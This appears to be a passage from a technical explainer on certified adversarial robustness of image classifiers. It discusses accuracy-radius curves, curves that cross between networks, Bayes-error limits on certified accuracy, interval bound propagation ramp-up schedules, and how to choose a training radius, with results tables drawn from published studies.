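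Curves with different shapes can also have the same average certified radius (ACR). Qu and colleagues report an ACR of 0.275 for a smoothed classifier on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A network could reach that figure by certifying 55% of images up to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, or 27.5% up to 1.0.

### A measured curve and its bounds

Gowal and colleagues report MNIST results at evaluation radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, presumably all from one network with a training radius of 0.4. They tested it with PGD attacks, with mixed-integer programming (MIP) and with IBP alone. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

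| Evaluation radius | Under attack | Certified with MIP | Certified with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.34% | 98.34% | 98.34% |
| 0.2 | 96.10% | 95.52% | 95.47% |
| 0.3 | 93.88% | 91.95% | 91.79% |
| 0.4 | 89.66% | 85.12% | 84.99% |

With MIP, the curve falls by 2.8 points up to a radius of 0.2, another 3.6 up to 0.3 and another 6.8 up to 0.4, so it steepens towards the training radius. Because the curve never rises, these four points also show that the ACR up to a radius of 0.4, which is the area under the curve, is between 0.368 and 0.384, close to the maximum of 0.4. The area would be 0.368 if accuracy dropped to the next value immediately after each measured radius, and 0.384 if it dropped only on reaching the next radius.

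The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The gap between those two grows from 0.6 points at radius 0.2 to 4.5 points at 0.4. Part of it may come from images that the verifier couldn't settle within its ten-minute limit.

A better verifier can only enlarge certified radii, so it raises the curve or leaves it unchanged. For this MNIST network, IBP and MIP give nearly the same curve. For the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255, IBP fails to certify about 12% of the images that MIP can certify at that radius, compared with about 1.5% for the network trained at 8/255, at its training radius. On SVHN, at a radius of 0.01, the verified error is 39.35% with IBP and 37.60% with MIP, so IBP misses about 3% of the images that MIP can certify.

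These gaps come from different networks, so they don't show that IBP gets closer to MIP as one network is evaluated at larger radii. The gap more likely shrinks because the training radius grows, since IBP training at a larger radius produces tighter bounds. For any one network, the IBP and MIP curves both start at clean accuracy and eventually fall to a very low level, so the gap between them is widest at some intermediate radius.

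The verifier matters most for networks not trained to be verifiable. For the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues, true robust accuracy may still be high at 2/255, but certified accuracy has already collapsed.

### The choice of norm

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed studying robustness as a function of the radius instead of at a single value. Their robustness curve shows, for each radius, the share of inputs on which some perturbation within that radius leads to an error. Subtracting this share from one gives the true accuracy at that radius, which depends on exact distances to the decision boundary, not certified radii.

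They used these curves to ask whether the norm matters, and found that for a linear classifier it only stretches or compresses the radius axis. The distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by a norm of the weights, and changing the perturbation norm changes only the divisor. For the classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 + 11x_2)$ in the two-feature example, the divisor is $1 + 11 = 12$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt{1 + 121} \approx 11.05$ for $\ell_2$. Every $\ell_2$ radius is about 9% larger than the $\ell_\infty$ radius for the same input, and the curve otherwise looks the same.

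When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can change the shape of the accuracy-radius curve. Göpfert and colleagues use the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$ as the boundary and place all the data at an $\ell_2$ distance of exactly 1 from it. Accuracy then drops from full to zero in a single step in the $\ell_2$ norm, but in several steps in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The point $(0, -1)$ is at distance 1 from the parabola in both norms. The point $(1.21, -0.46)$ is also at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1, but its $\ell_\infty$ distance is only 0.71 because the shortest path to the parabola runs diagonally.

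### Curves that cross

The curves of networks A and B cross twice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives a similar example with two classifiers that both separate a toy dataset perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that passes very close to half the points and stays far from the rest. The other has a wavy boundary that keeps a moderate distance from every point. The smooth classifier is robust on half the points at both radius $\epsilon$ and radius $2\epsilon$, while the wavy one is robust on all points at $\epsilon$ and none at $2\epsilon$.

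They also prove that such reversals can follow any pattern over finitely many radii. For any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. In the main text, they claim this for any two disjoint sets, which is too broad, because if two curves never rise, one can't be higher at every rational radius while the other is higher at every irrational radius. The finite result still covers any set of radii that someone could test.

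The proof needs only points on a line and two classifiers, each with one cut-off. Suppose that 60% of the points lie at $-3.5$ and have label 0, and 40% lie at $2.5$ and have label 1. Cut-offs at $-2$ and $2$ both classify every point correctly. The cut-off at $-2$ is 1.5 from the label-0 points and 4.5 from the label-1 points, so the first classifier is robust on all the data at radius 1 but on only 40% at radius 2. The cut-off at $2$ is 0.5 from the label-1 points and 5.5 from the label-0 points, so the second classifier is robust on 60% of the data at both radii. The more robust classifier at radius 1 is therefore the less robust one at radius 2. Each curve depends on a different group of points over this range, so adding more points at suitable distances produces any number of further crossings.

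Risse and colleagues then compared five CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture, using attacks to estimate their robust accuracy. One was trained with COAP, the convex relaxation method from the previous section, and two with maximum-margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes decision boundaries away from the training inputs. The table gives the networks' accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ attack, converted from their errors.

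| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| COAP | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robustly trained networks, four of the six pairs change order between 1/255 and 8/255. The adversarially trained network falls from first to last. Two of the four reversals depend on a one-point difference at one of the radii and may be noise. The reversal between adversarial training and COAP is much clearer, since adversarial training leads by five points at 1/255 and COAP leads by 19 points at 8/255.

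Certified curves cross too, and these crossings matter most for choosing a training radius. In the MNIST results of Gowal and colleagues, the network with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the network with the best certified accuracy at 0.2 was trained at 0.4. Each network is ahead at one of the two radii, so their curves must cross between 0.1 and 0.2.

The largest recent comparison is *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026), which covers 30 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of them adversarially trained. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class, rather than attacking at a fixed radius, and the sizes of these perturbations are enough to draw the whole curve. The attacks can miss the smallest perturbation, so each measured size is an upper bound. The estimated curve therefore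 lies on or above the true one, and more computation can only lower the estimate.

One of their CIFAR-10 pairs resembles networks A and B. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the usual reference radius in their comparison, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations has 70.3% accuracy, and a network trained against three norms at once has 58.9%. Beyond that radius the order reverses, and the network trained against three norms has a slightly larger area under its curve. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the CIFAR-10 network with the largest area has 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, while the network with the second-largest area has 67.9%, so those two curves must also cross.

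Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks at ten different radii. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places, and under $\ell_\infty$ all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. Rankings can exaggerate small differences, especially at radii where most networks' accuracy is close to zero, but some of the reversals between individual pairs are large.

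They suggest using the whole curve to reject weak networks early. If a new network's curve already lies below an established network's curve after a weak attack that takes little compute, a stronger attack on the new network can't reverse the result. But this doesn't settle which network is more robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy and might fall under better attacks. The comparison at a given radius is conclusive only if one network's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

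### Beyond the training radius

There is a simple reason to expect a steep drop just past the training radius. Many training losses give little or no reward for making an input robust beyond it. In *MACER*, Zhai and colleagues penalise a correctly classified input by

$$\lambda\max(\epsilon + \tilde\epsilon - R,\ 0),$$

where $R$ is its certified radius, $\tilde\epsilon$ is a small safety margin and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty disappears once $R$ reaches $\epsilon + \tilde\epsilon$. The hinge loss for Lipschitz networks behaves the same way. The cross-entropy loss used with IBP never quite reaches zero, but its pull weakens as the worst-case margin grows. Certified radii should therefore collect just beyond the target, much as network B's all lie at 8.

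Evidence on the shape of the curve is mixed. Risse and colleagues plotted accuracy-radius curves for networks trained with MMR and adversarial training on four image datasets. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) change slope at about 0.1, the radius used in training. The researchers suggest that these networks may have overfitted to that radius, with training moving the decision boundaries just far enough from the images to make the networks robust at 0.1.

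They report no such change for CIFAR-10, where the training radius was 2/255. The network in the table above, apparently the same one, loses about 7 points of accuracy under attack for each 1/255 increase in radius from 1/255 to 4/255, and about 5 points for each 1/255 after that. That accuracy is still 37% at twice the training radius and 16% at four times. Certified accuracy might fall faster, because bounds that are tight enough at the training radius usually become looser as the box grows.

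The curve for the MNIST network trained at 0.4 must drop very steeply after that radius, for a reason unrelated to the loss. At a radius of 0.5, every ball contains the same mid-grey image, so only images from one class, at most about 11% of the test set, can be certified. Certified accuracy therefore falls from 85% at 0.4 to 11% or less at 0.5, after losing only 13 points between 0 and 0.4. Randomized smoothing curves also end sharply, but the noise level and the number of noisy samples determine the radius where they end.

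### Limits for any classifier

The mid-grey image is an extreme case of a more general limit. If two images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, no classifier can certify both at a radius of $D/2$ or more, because the balls around them meet.

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such distances in several datasets. The $\ell_\infty$ values are 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Halving them gives the radius at which the first conflict appears:

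| Dataset | Closest pair from different classes | First conflict |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (about 34/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (about 9/255) |

The distances between the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images measured would allow a classifier to certify all of them at 8/255. Even at 34/255, the closest pair alone would reduce the number it could certify by only one.

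But a classifier must also work on new images, some of which may lie between the measured ones. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) therefore studies the underlying distribution of images. It starts from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. This error is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a photograph that could show either a cat or the back of a dog. Requiring robustness acts like blurring each class's distribution over the perturbation ball. The blurred classes overlap more, so the lowest possible error rises with the radius.

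A one-dimensional example shows how this limits the curve. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly, one from $-0.9$ to $0.1$ and the other from $-0.1$ to $0.9$. The classes overlap between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, where the best classifier can only guess, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A classifier that splits the line at zero can't certify any input within $r$ of the split. Its robust accuracy is $0.9 - r$, and no other classifier does better until $r = 0.4$, where always predicting the same class also gives 50%. The limit therefore starts below 100% and falls steadily, even though the classifier is ideal and every distance is exact.

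Zhang and Sun estimate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. They compare it with the best published results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The 2023 figure matches SABR's published result at 2/255. If their estimate is right, there is little left to gain at that radius, where the best MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues reaches 64.54% certified accuracy. On every dataset Zhang and Sun studied, the limit fell as the radius grew.

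But there are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Nobody knows the true distribution of images, so the estimate depends on how the researchers model the space between known images. Adversarially trained networks also seem to exceed the limit. In the experiments of Scionis and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 network keeps 67.9% accuracy under attack at 8/255, where the limit should be lower than at 2/255. The PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues keeps 72.41% at 2/255. These results don't disprove the limit, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, but the limit can hold only if strong attacks miss adversarial examples on a substantial number of images.

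## Why is the radius raised gradually during training?

IBP training normally starts at a radius of zero and raises it over many epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. This phase is called ramp-up. Often a warm-up comes first, in which the network trains on clean images only. (Some papers use "warmup" for both phases together.)

The radius is raised gradually because interval bounds widen at every layer of an untrained network. At the full radius, they become so wide that the certified loss depends almost entirely on the weights rather than the images. Training can then stall or produce a network that gives the same answer for every image.

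### How interval widths grow in an untrained network

IBP multiplies interval widths by the absolute values of the weights, so if a neuron has $n$ inputs and the weights are random, the expected width grows by a factor of $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$, where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves it on average, because random weights make an interval as likely to lie below zero as above. From one layer to the next, the expected width therefore changes by a factor of

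$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|,$$

which *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* calls the difference gain. Under a common default, Xavier initialisation, this factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$. The individual weights get smaller as $n$ grows, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their absolute values still add up to more in larger layers.

In that paper's seven-layer convolutional network, the factors multiply quickly. At a radius of 8/255, each input interval is 16/255 wide, or about 0.063. The first layer has no ReLU before it, so its factor isn't halved. The table leaves out biases and normalisation layers.

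| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Factor | Expected interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | – | 0.063 |
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.60 | 0.16 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 0.98 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 5.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 50 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 423 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 19,100 |
| Output | 512 | 5.66 | 108,000 |

The output intervals are about 1.7 million times as wide as the input intervals, while the clean values shrink. With these weights, each layer after the first multiplies the variance of the clean values by about 1/6, and so multiplies their typical size by about 0.4.

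Much of this growth comes from the looseness of IBP bounds, which gets worse with depth, rather than from the real effect of the perturbation.

### What the loss rewards at full radius

When the output intervals are 108,000 wide, the worst-case logit is roughly −54,000 for the true class and 54,000 for every other class, so the certified loss is about 108,000. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a certified loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

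Differences between images barely affect a loss of 108,000, so the gradient is nearly the same for every image and mostly pushes the network to narrow its intervals. It can do this by shrinking its weights or by turning its ReLUs off. A ReLU whose upper bound is below zero outputs exactly zero for every allowed perturbation, so its output interval has zero width. If this happens to a whole layer, the network's output no longer depends on the image. Gradients don't pass through inactive ReLUs, so training can't easily turn them back on.

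This is apparently what happened when Gowal and colleagues left out the ramp-up on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. None of their networks trained successfully, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always predicts "one" has this accuracy. They chose such a large radius to test the limits of IBP, so the experiment doesn't show that ramp-up is equally necessary at small radii.

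Gowal and colleagues say the main reason for raising the radius gradually is that the intervals can explode. IBP-trained networks have limited capacity, which favours larger networks, but the intervals grow faster in larger networks.

At a small radius the certified loss is close to the clean loss, so the network can learn to classify while it learns to narrow its intervals. Suppose the true class leads by 5 on the clean image. IBP can certify the prediction only if the output intervals are less than 5 wide. At a radius of 8/255, they can therefore be at most 80 times as wide as the input intervals, but initially they are 1.7 million times as wide. At a thousandth of that radius, they could be up to 80,000 times as wide. Each small increase in the radius then tightens the requirement a little, and the network starts each step from weights that almost meet it. *Fast Certified Robust Training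 with Short Warmup* describes a long ramp-up as, in effect, a compute-heavy search for good initial weights.

### Linear and smoothed schedules

Gowal and colleagues increase the radius $\epsilon$ and lower the weight $\kappa$ of the clean loss together. At training step $t$, with $T_w$ steps of warm-up and $T_r$ steps of ramp-up,

$$p = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t-T_w}{T_r}\right)\right), \qquad \epsilon = p\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - p\,(1-\kappa_{\text{final}}).$$

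The certified loss matters very little at first because both its weight and its radius start at zero. In the CIFAR-10 runs for 8/255, the radius rises to 8.8/255, so it is 4.4/255 halfway through the ramp-up, at step 30,000. At that step, the certified loss has a weight of 0.25 if $\kappa$ ends at 1/2. Final values of 0 and 1/2 were tried for $\kappa$, and the better result was kept.

| Dataset | Warm-up steps | Ramp-up steps | Total steps | Ramp-up in epochs |
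|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,600 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 80 |

The ramp-up takes half of the training steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On all three datasets, the learning rate stays at its initial value until the ramp-up ends, presumably because the network still has to change a lot while the radius is rising.

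Gowal and colleagues say that raising the radius gradually is necessary, but say only that lowering $\kappa$ slowly helps produce networks with higher clean accuracy.

A linear schedule raises the radius at the same rate from the beginning, when the intervals are at their widest. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* uses a smoothed schedule instead, which rises exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. An exponential curve can't start at exactly zero, but a fourth power can, and it has much the same shape. If $s$ is the completed share of the ramp-up, and the two parts meet with the same value and slope, the formula is

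$$\frac{\epsilon(s)}{\epsilon_{\text{train}}} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{256\,s^4}{13} & \text{for } s \le \tfrac14,\\[2ex] \dfrac{16s-3}{13} & \text{for } s \ge \tfrac14.\end{cases}$$

For a ramp-up of 80 epochs to 8/255, the two schedules give these radii, in units of 1/255:

| Epochs into ramp-up | Linear | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 3.08 |
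| 60 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 80 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The linear and smoothed schedules differ most in the first few epochs. If the network still had its initial weights after 5 epochs, its output intervals would be about 6,800 wide under the linear schedule and 33 under the smoothed one.

### Penalising wide intervals

If wide intervals are what makes a long ramp-up necessary, a training loss that penalises them should allow a shorter one. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tested this by adding the squared interval widths of every layer to the loss of Gowal and colleagues. The extra term is

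$$\sum_{k}\lVert \overline{z}_k - \underline{z}_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $\underline{z}_k$ and $\overline{z}_k$ are the lower and upper bounds at layer $k$. The new term acts on each layer directly, whereas the ordinary IBP loss depends on the hidden intervals only through their effect on the output.

One experiment on MNIST, with a target radius of 0.4, raised the radius 2.5 times as fast as Gowal and colleagues did, which shortened the ramp-up from about 17 epochs to 7. With plain IBP training, the smallest network failed to converge and its hidden intervals never stabilized. With an added penalty on the interval widths, it converged. This is good evidence that interval widths caused the failure, because both runs used the same fast ramp-up and differed only in the penalty.

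Plain IBP also had trouble on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with the original schedule. The clean error soon fell to about 20%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero for more than 100 epochs. With the extra term, it improved steadily. The long plateau may partly reflect how certified accuracy was measured. Morawiecki and colleagues say that the CIFAR-10 ramp-up lasts 150 epochs. If they measured certified accuracy at 4/255 throughout, there was little reason to expect tight bounds at that radius while the network was still training at a smaller one. Their figure of 150 epochs also differs from the 1,600 implied by Gowal and colleagues' step counts and batch size, and may refer to a shorter version of the schedule.

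The extra term made training faster and more stable, but its effect on final accuracy was mixed. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.5% for the medium network and fell by about half a point for the small and large ones. The small network also lost almost five points of clean accuracy. On SVHN at 8/255, the small network gained about seven points of certified accuracy and the large one lost about seven.

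Their best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is 39.9% certified accuracy, from the smallest network. This result needs some caution because it is more than four points above the 35.27% that Kaulen and colleagues reached in 2026 with a newer method and extensive tuning.

### Better initial weights and shorter ramp-ups

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* combines three measures to shorten the ramp-up. The first draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the difference gain exactly 1. In the seven-layer network, the intervals would then double to 0.125 in the first layer and keep that width to the output.

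These smaller weights also shrink the clean values, whose typical size falls by a factor of about 14 in a layer with 576 inputs per neuron. The intervals therefore widen almost as fast as before relative to the values they bound. The new initialisation brings the certified loss down to a reasonable size but doesn't by itself make predictions much easier to certify.

The second measure is batch normalisation (BatchNorm) after every layer. BatchNorm shifts and rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance, using statistics computed here on clean images. This centres the intervals near zero, which keeps more ReLUs active. With the other two measures in place, removing BatchNorm raised the share of inactive ReLUs on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 91% and lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 30.1%.

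The third measure adds two penalties during ramp-up. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input intervals. It has an upper limit, so even enormous intervals can't dominate the loss. The other applies when active ReLUs contribute less than half or more than twice as much as inactive ones to a layer's mean or variance. Both penalties have the weight

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

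Their weight is half its initial value when the radius is halfway to its target, and zero at the end of the ramp-up. From then on, training minimises only the certified loss.

The researchers tested combinations of these measures on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The shorter runs last 70 epochs, including 20 of ramp-up, and the longer runs last 160 epochs, including 80 of ramp-up. Each figure is the mean of five runs, converted here from error rates.

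| Measures | Clean, 20-epoch ramp-up | Certified, 20-epoch ramp-up | Clean, 80-epoch ramp-up | Certified, 80-epoch ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 29.8% | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| BatchNorm | 41.3% | 30.1% | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| BatchNorm and initialisation | 41.1% | 30.4% | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| BatchNorm and penalties | 41.2% | 30.7% | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| All three | 43.4% | 31.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% |

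The new initialisation has no clear benefit with BatchNorm alone, which fits the argument that relative widths hardly change, but it does help once the penalties are added. Measurements of total interval growth in the network with BatchNorm also suggest that the initialisation's early advantage is brief. On a logarithmic scale, the gap in growth between the two initialisations fell from 4.7 in the first epoch to 0.7 within a few epochs.

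With all three measures, the 70-epoch run has slightly higher certified accuracy than the 160-epoch run without them. Using the longer schedule with the measures adds another three points, so a long schedule does more than avoid exploding intervals. The table doesn't show whether the longer ramp-up is responsible, because the longer runs also spend 79 epochs at the full radius instead of 49.

Newer schedules need much less training time than older ones. Training for 160 epochs takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 45 processor-hours for the 3,200 epochs used by Gowal and colleagues. With the shorter schedule, IBP also certifies about three percentage points more of the test images. On Tiny ImageNet, training for 80 epochs gave 17.6% certified accuracy, compared with 15.9% for an earlier result that took 800 epochs.

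Another approach, which Gowal and colleagues had suggested, is to use tighter bounds early in training. CROWN-IBP does this by mixing IBP with a linear relaxation during ramp-up, and the share of IBP rises with the radius until the relaxation is no longer used. This can work well in long runs, but in the 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, a fast version of CROWN-IBP certified 30.3% of test images, fewer than plain IBP with BatchNorm.

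### Training at a fixed radius in theory

Wang and colleagues prove that IBP training can succeed without ramp-up if the radius is small enough. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights, trained at a fixed radius. If the hidden layer is also wide enough, training very probably reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example.

The proof covers a simplified case with only two classes, infinitely small gradient steps, and training that changes only the first layer. It also assumes that no two training inputs can be perturbed so that one becomes a multiple of the other. This assumption fails at large radii, for instance at 0.5, where every ball contains the mid-grey image.

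The radius must be no larger than a limit that is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}\,n^3},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, $n$ is here the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The term $\lambda_0$ depends on the data and is larger when the training examples are easier for the network to tell apart. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and 50,000 training images, the denominator is about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. The theorem therefore almost certainly covers only radii far smaller than 2/255.

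Above the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee, however wide the network is. In comparable results for standard training, a wide enough network is always sufficient. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of IBP training. The missing guarantee doesn't prove that training fails above the limit, and they don't analyse a rising radius, so the evidence for ramp-up is still experimental.

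### Stability and final accuracy

Ramp-up can also improve networks that would have trained without it. An example comes from text classification, where Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained networks whose predictions provably stay the same when any of the words in a text are replaced by similar ones. The median film review in their data has $10^{31}$ possible versions, too many to check one by one.

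A network represents each word by a list of numbers, so the possible replacements for a word are a set of points, and IBP starts from the smallest box that contains them. This box has no natural radius, so Jia and colleagues imitate one by scaling the box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1. If one of the word's numbers is 0.2 and the corresponding numbers for its replacements range from −0.1 to 0.8, then $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives the interval from 0.05 to 0.5. The intermediate boxes don't correspond to any particular set of replacement words and are used only to make training easier.

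Using the full boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five percentage points, a clear loss but much smaller than the collapse on MNIST. One likely reason is that these text networks have few layers through which the intervals can grow.

The Tiny ImageNet results in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* come closer to isolating the effect of ramp-up length, because the total training length stays at 80 epochs. All of these runs trained successfully at a radius of 1/255 and include BatchNorm. Those labelled "Improved IBP" also use the new initialisation and the penalties.

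| Network and method | Clean, 10-epoch ramp-up | Clean, 20-epoch ramp-up | Certified, 10-epoch ramp-up | Certified, 20-epoch ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer, plain IBP | 24.5% | 25.3% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Seven-layer, improved IBP | 24.8% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Wide-ResNet, plain IBP | 24.1% | 24.4% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, improved IBP | 25.1% | 25.4% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| ResNeXt, plain IBP | 17.6% | 18.3% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
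| ResNeXt, improved IBP | 19.8% | 21.1% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

The longer ramp-up improves clean accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points, while certified accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Most of these differences could individually be noise, but all six are unlikely to favour the longer ramp-up by chance. The cause is less certain, because a longer ramp-up also leaves fewer epochs at the full radius, which could raise clean accuracy on its own. CROWN-IBP shows no such consistent pattern.

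The best ramp-up length also seems to depend on the dataset and training method. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that ramp-up length shifts the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Longer ramp-ups helped SABR on CIFAR-10, while shorter ones helped it on Tiny ImageNet. Once training is stable, ramp-up length is another setting to tune.

Adversarial training can also become unstable when the radius rises too abruptly, as happened in 2025 experiments that fine-tuned networks with no prior robustness and jumped from zero to the full radius. These experiments measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Exploding intervals can't explain the instability, because adversarial training doesn't compute interval bounds.

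## Should the training radius equal the evaluation radius?

Networks often do best when the training radius is somewhat larger than the evaluation radius. The usual explanation is that certified radii tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, so the training radius needs some margin. If the margin is too large, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in guarantees. Training below the evaluation radius keeps more clean accuracy, but few predictions may then be certifiable at the evaluation radius.

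### The best training radius on MNIST

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows which training radius gave the lowest error at each evaluation radius. The error is verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) for IBP and COAP, and error under a PGD attack for adversarial training.

| Evaluation radius | IBP | COAP | Adversarial training |
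|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | trained at 0.2: 2.23% | trained at 0.1: 3.01% | trained at 0.2: 1.34% |
| 0.2 | trained at 0.4: 4.48% | trained at 0.2: 7.27% | trained at 0.4: 2.39% |
| 0.3 | trained at 0.4: 8.05% | trained at 0.3: 26.92% | trained at 0.4: 3.73% |
| 0.4 | trained at 0.4: 14.88% | – | trained at 0.4: 5.52% |

IBP and adversarial training both did best with a training radius larger than the evaluation radius wherever one was available. COAP always did best with equal radii because its clean error, the error on unperturbed images, was too high at larger training radii. Verified error can't be lower than clean error. The COAP network trained at 0.2 has a clean error of 3.22%, so at an evaluation radius of 0.1 it can't match the 3.01% verified error of the network trained at 0.1. Similarly, the network trained at 0.3 has a clean error of 13.52%, well above the 7.27% verified error of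 the network trained and evaluated at 0.2. The IBP network trained at 0.4 has a clean error of only 1.66%, so it could still have the lowest verified error at smaller radii.

These experiments can't show how much larger than the evaluation radius the training radius should be, because the training radii tested are too far apart. For an evaluation radius of 0.1, the next larger training radius was 0.2, and 0.12 might have been better. For an evaluation radius of 0.4, the experiments included no larger training radius. Even a 10% increase would have meant training at 0.44, close to the hard limit of 0.5.

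### Why a surplus can help

Gowal and colleagues say only that higher training radii create robust models that "generalize better". The usual explanation is that robustness beyond the training radius barely lowers the loss, so many training images have certified radii only slightly above it. The network fits new images less well, so their margins are smaller and some of their certified radii fall below the training radius. If the training radius equals the evaluation radius, those images don't count as certified. If the training radius is larger, an image's certified radius can fall somewhat below it and still reach the evaluation radius.

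To see when the surplus is worth its cost, write certified accuracy as a product:

$$A(r) = C(\epsilon)\,S(\epsilon, r).$$

Raising the training radius $\epsilon$ lowers clean accuracy $C$ and normally raises $S$, the share of correctly classified test images that are certified at the evaluation radius $r$. Certified accuracy at $r$ is the product $CS$, so raising $\epsilon$ improves it as long as $S$ grows by a larger factor than $C$ shrinks.

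For example, the IBP network that Gowal and colleagues trained at 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 has 49.49% clean accuracy and 32.04% certified accuracy at 8/255, so $S$ is about 65%. Their network trained at 2.2/255 has 70.16% clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two, at about 3.1 points per 1/255, suggests that training at exactly 8/255 would have given about 52% clean accuracy. The surplus therefore improved certified accuracy if $S$ would have been below about 62% for the network trained at 8/255. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a small surplus doesn't have to raise $S$ by much to make up for the lost clean accuracy.

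The MNIST results fit the margin explanation fairly well. Adversarial training does better with a surplus even though it computes no bounds, so the benefit can't come only from tighter bounds. COAP's results are also compatible with that explanation, because COAP loses so much clean accuracy at larger radii that the loss could outweigh any gain in $S$.

However, testing this explanation directly would require comparing the certified radii of training images with those of test images, and Gowal and colleagues don't report that comparison. A larger training radius could also help by giving the certified loss more influence on training. Their loss gives the clean term a weight of up to one half even at the end of training, and a larger radius raises the certified term without changing the clean one. If that is the main reason, putting a higher weight on the certified loss should work about as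 well as using a larger radius.

### The customary 10% surplus

On CIFAR-10, the training radius is commonly set 10% above the evaluation radius. Gowal and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training at 2.2/255 to evaluate at 2/255, at 8.8/255 for 8/255, and at 0.011 for 0.01. Their main text describes the two radii as equal for these datasets, and only the appendix mentions the extra 10%.

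They don't explain why they chose 10% or compare it with other values. It is much smaller than the surpluses that did best on MNIST, which makes sense because clean accuracy falls much faster with the radius on CIFAR-10. Later researchers also trained above the evaluation radius, and Kaulen and colleagues cite *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* as an example.

### Lipschitz networks

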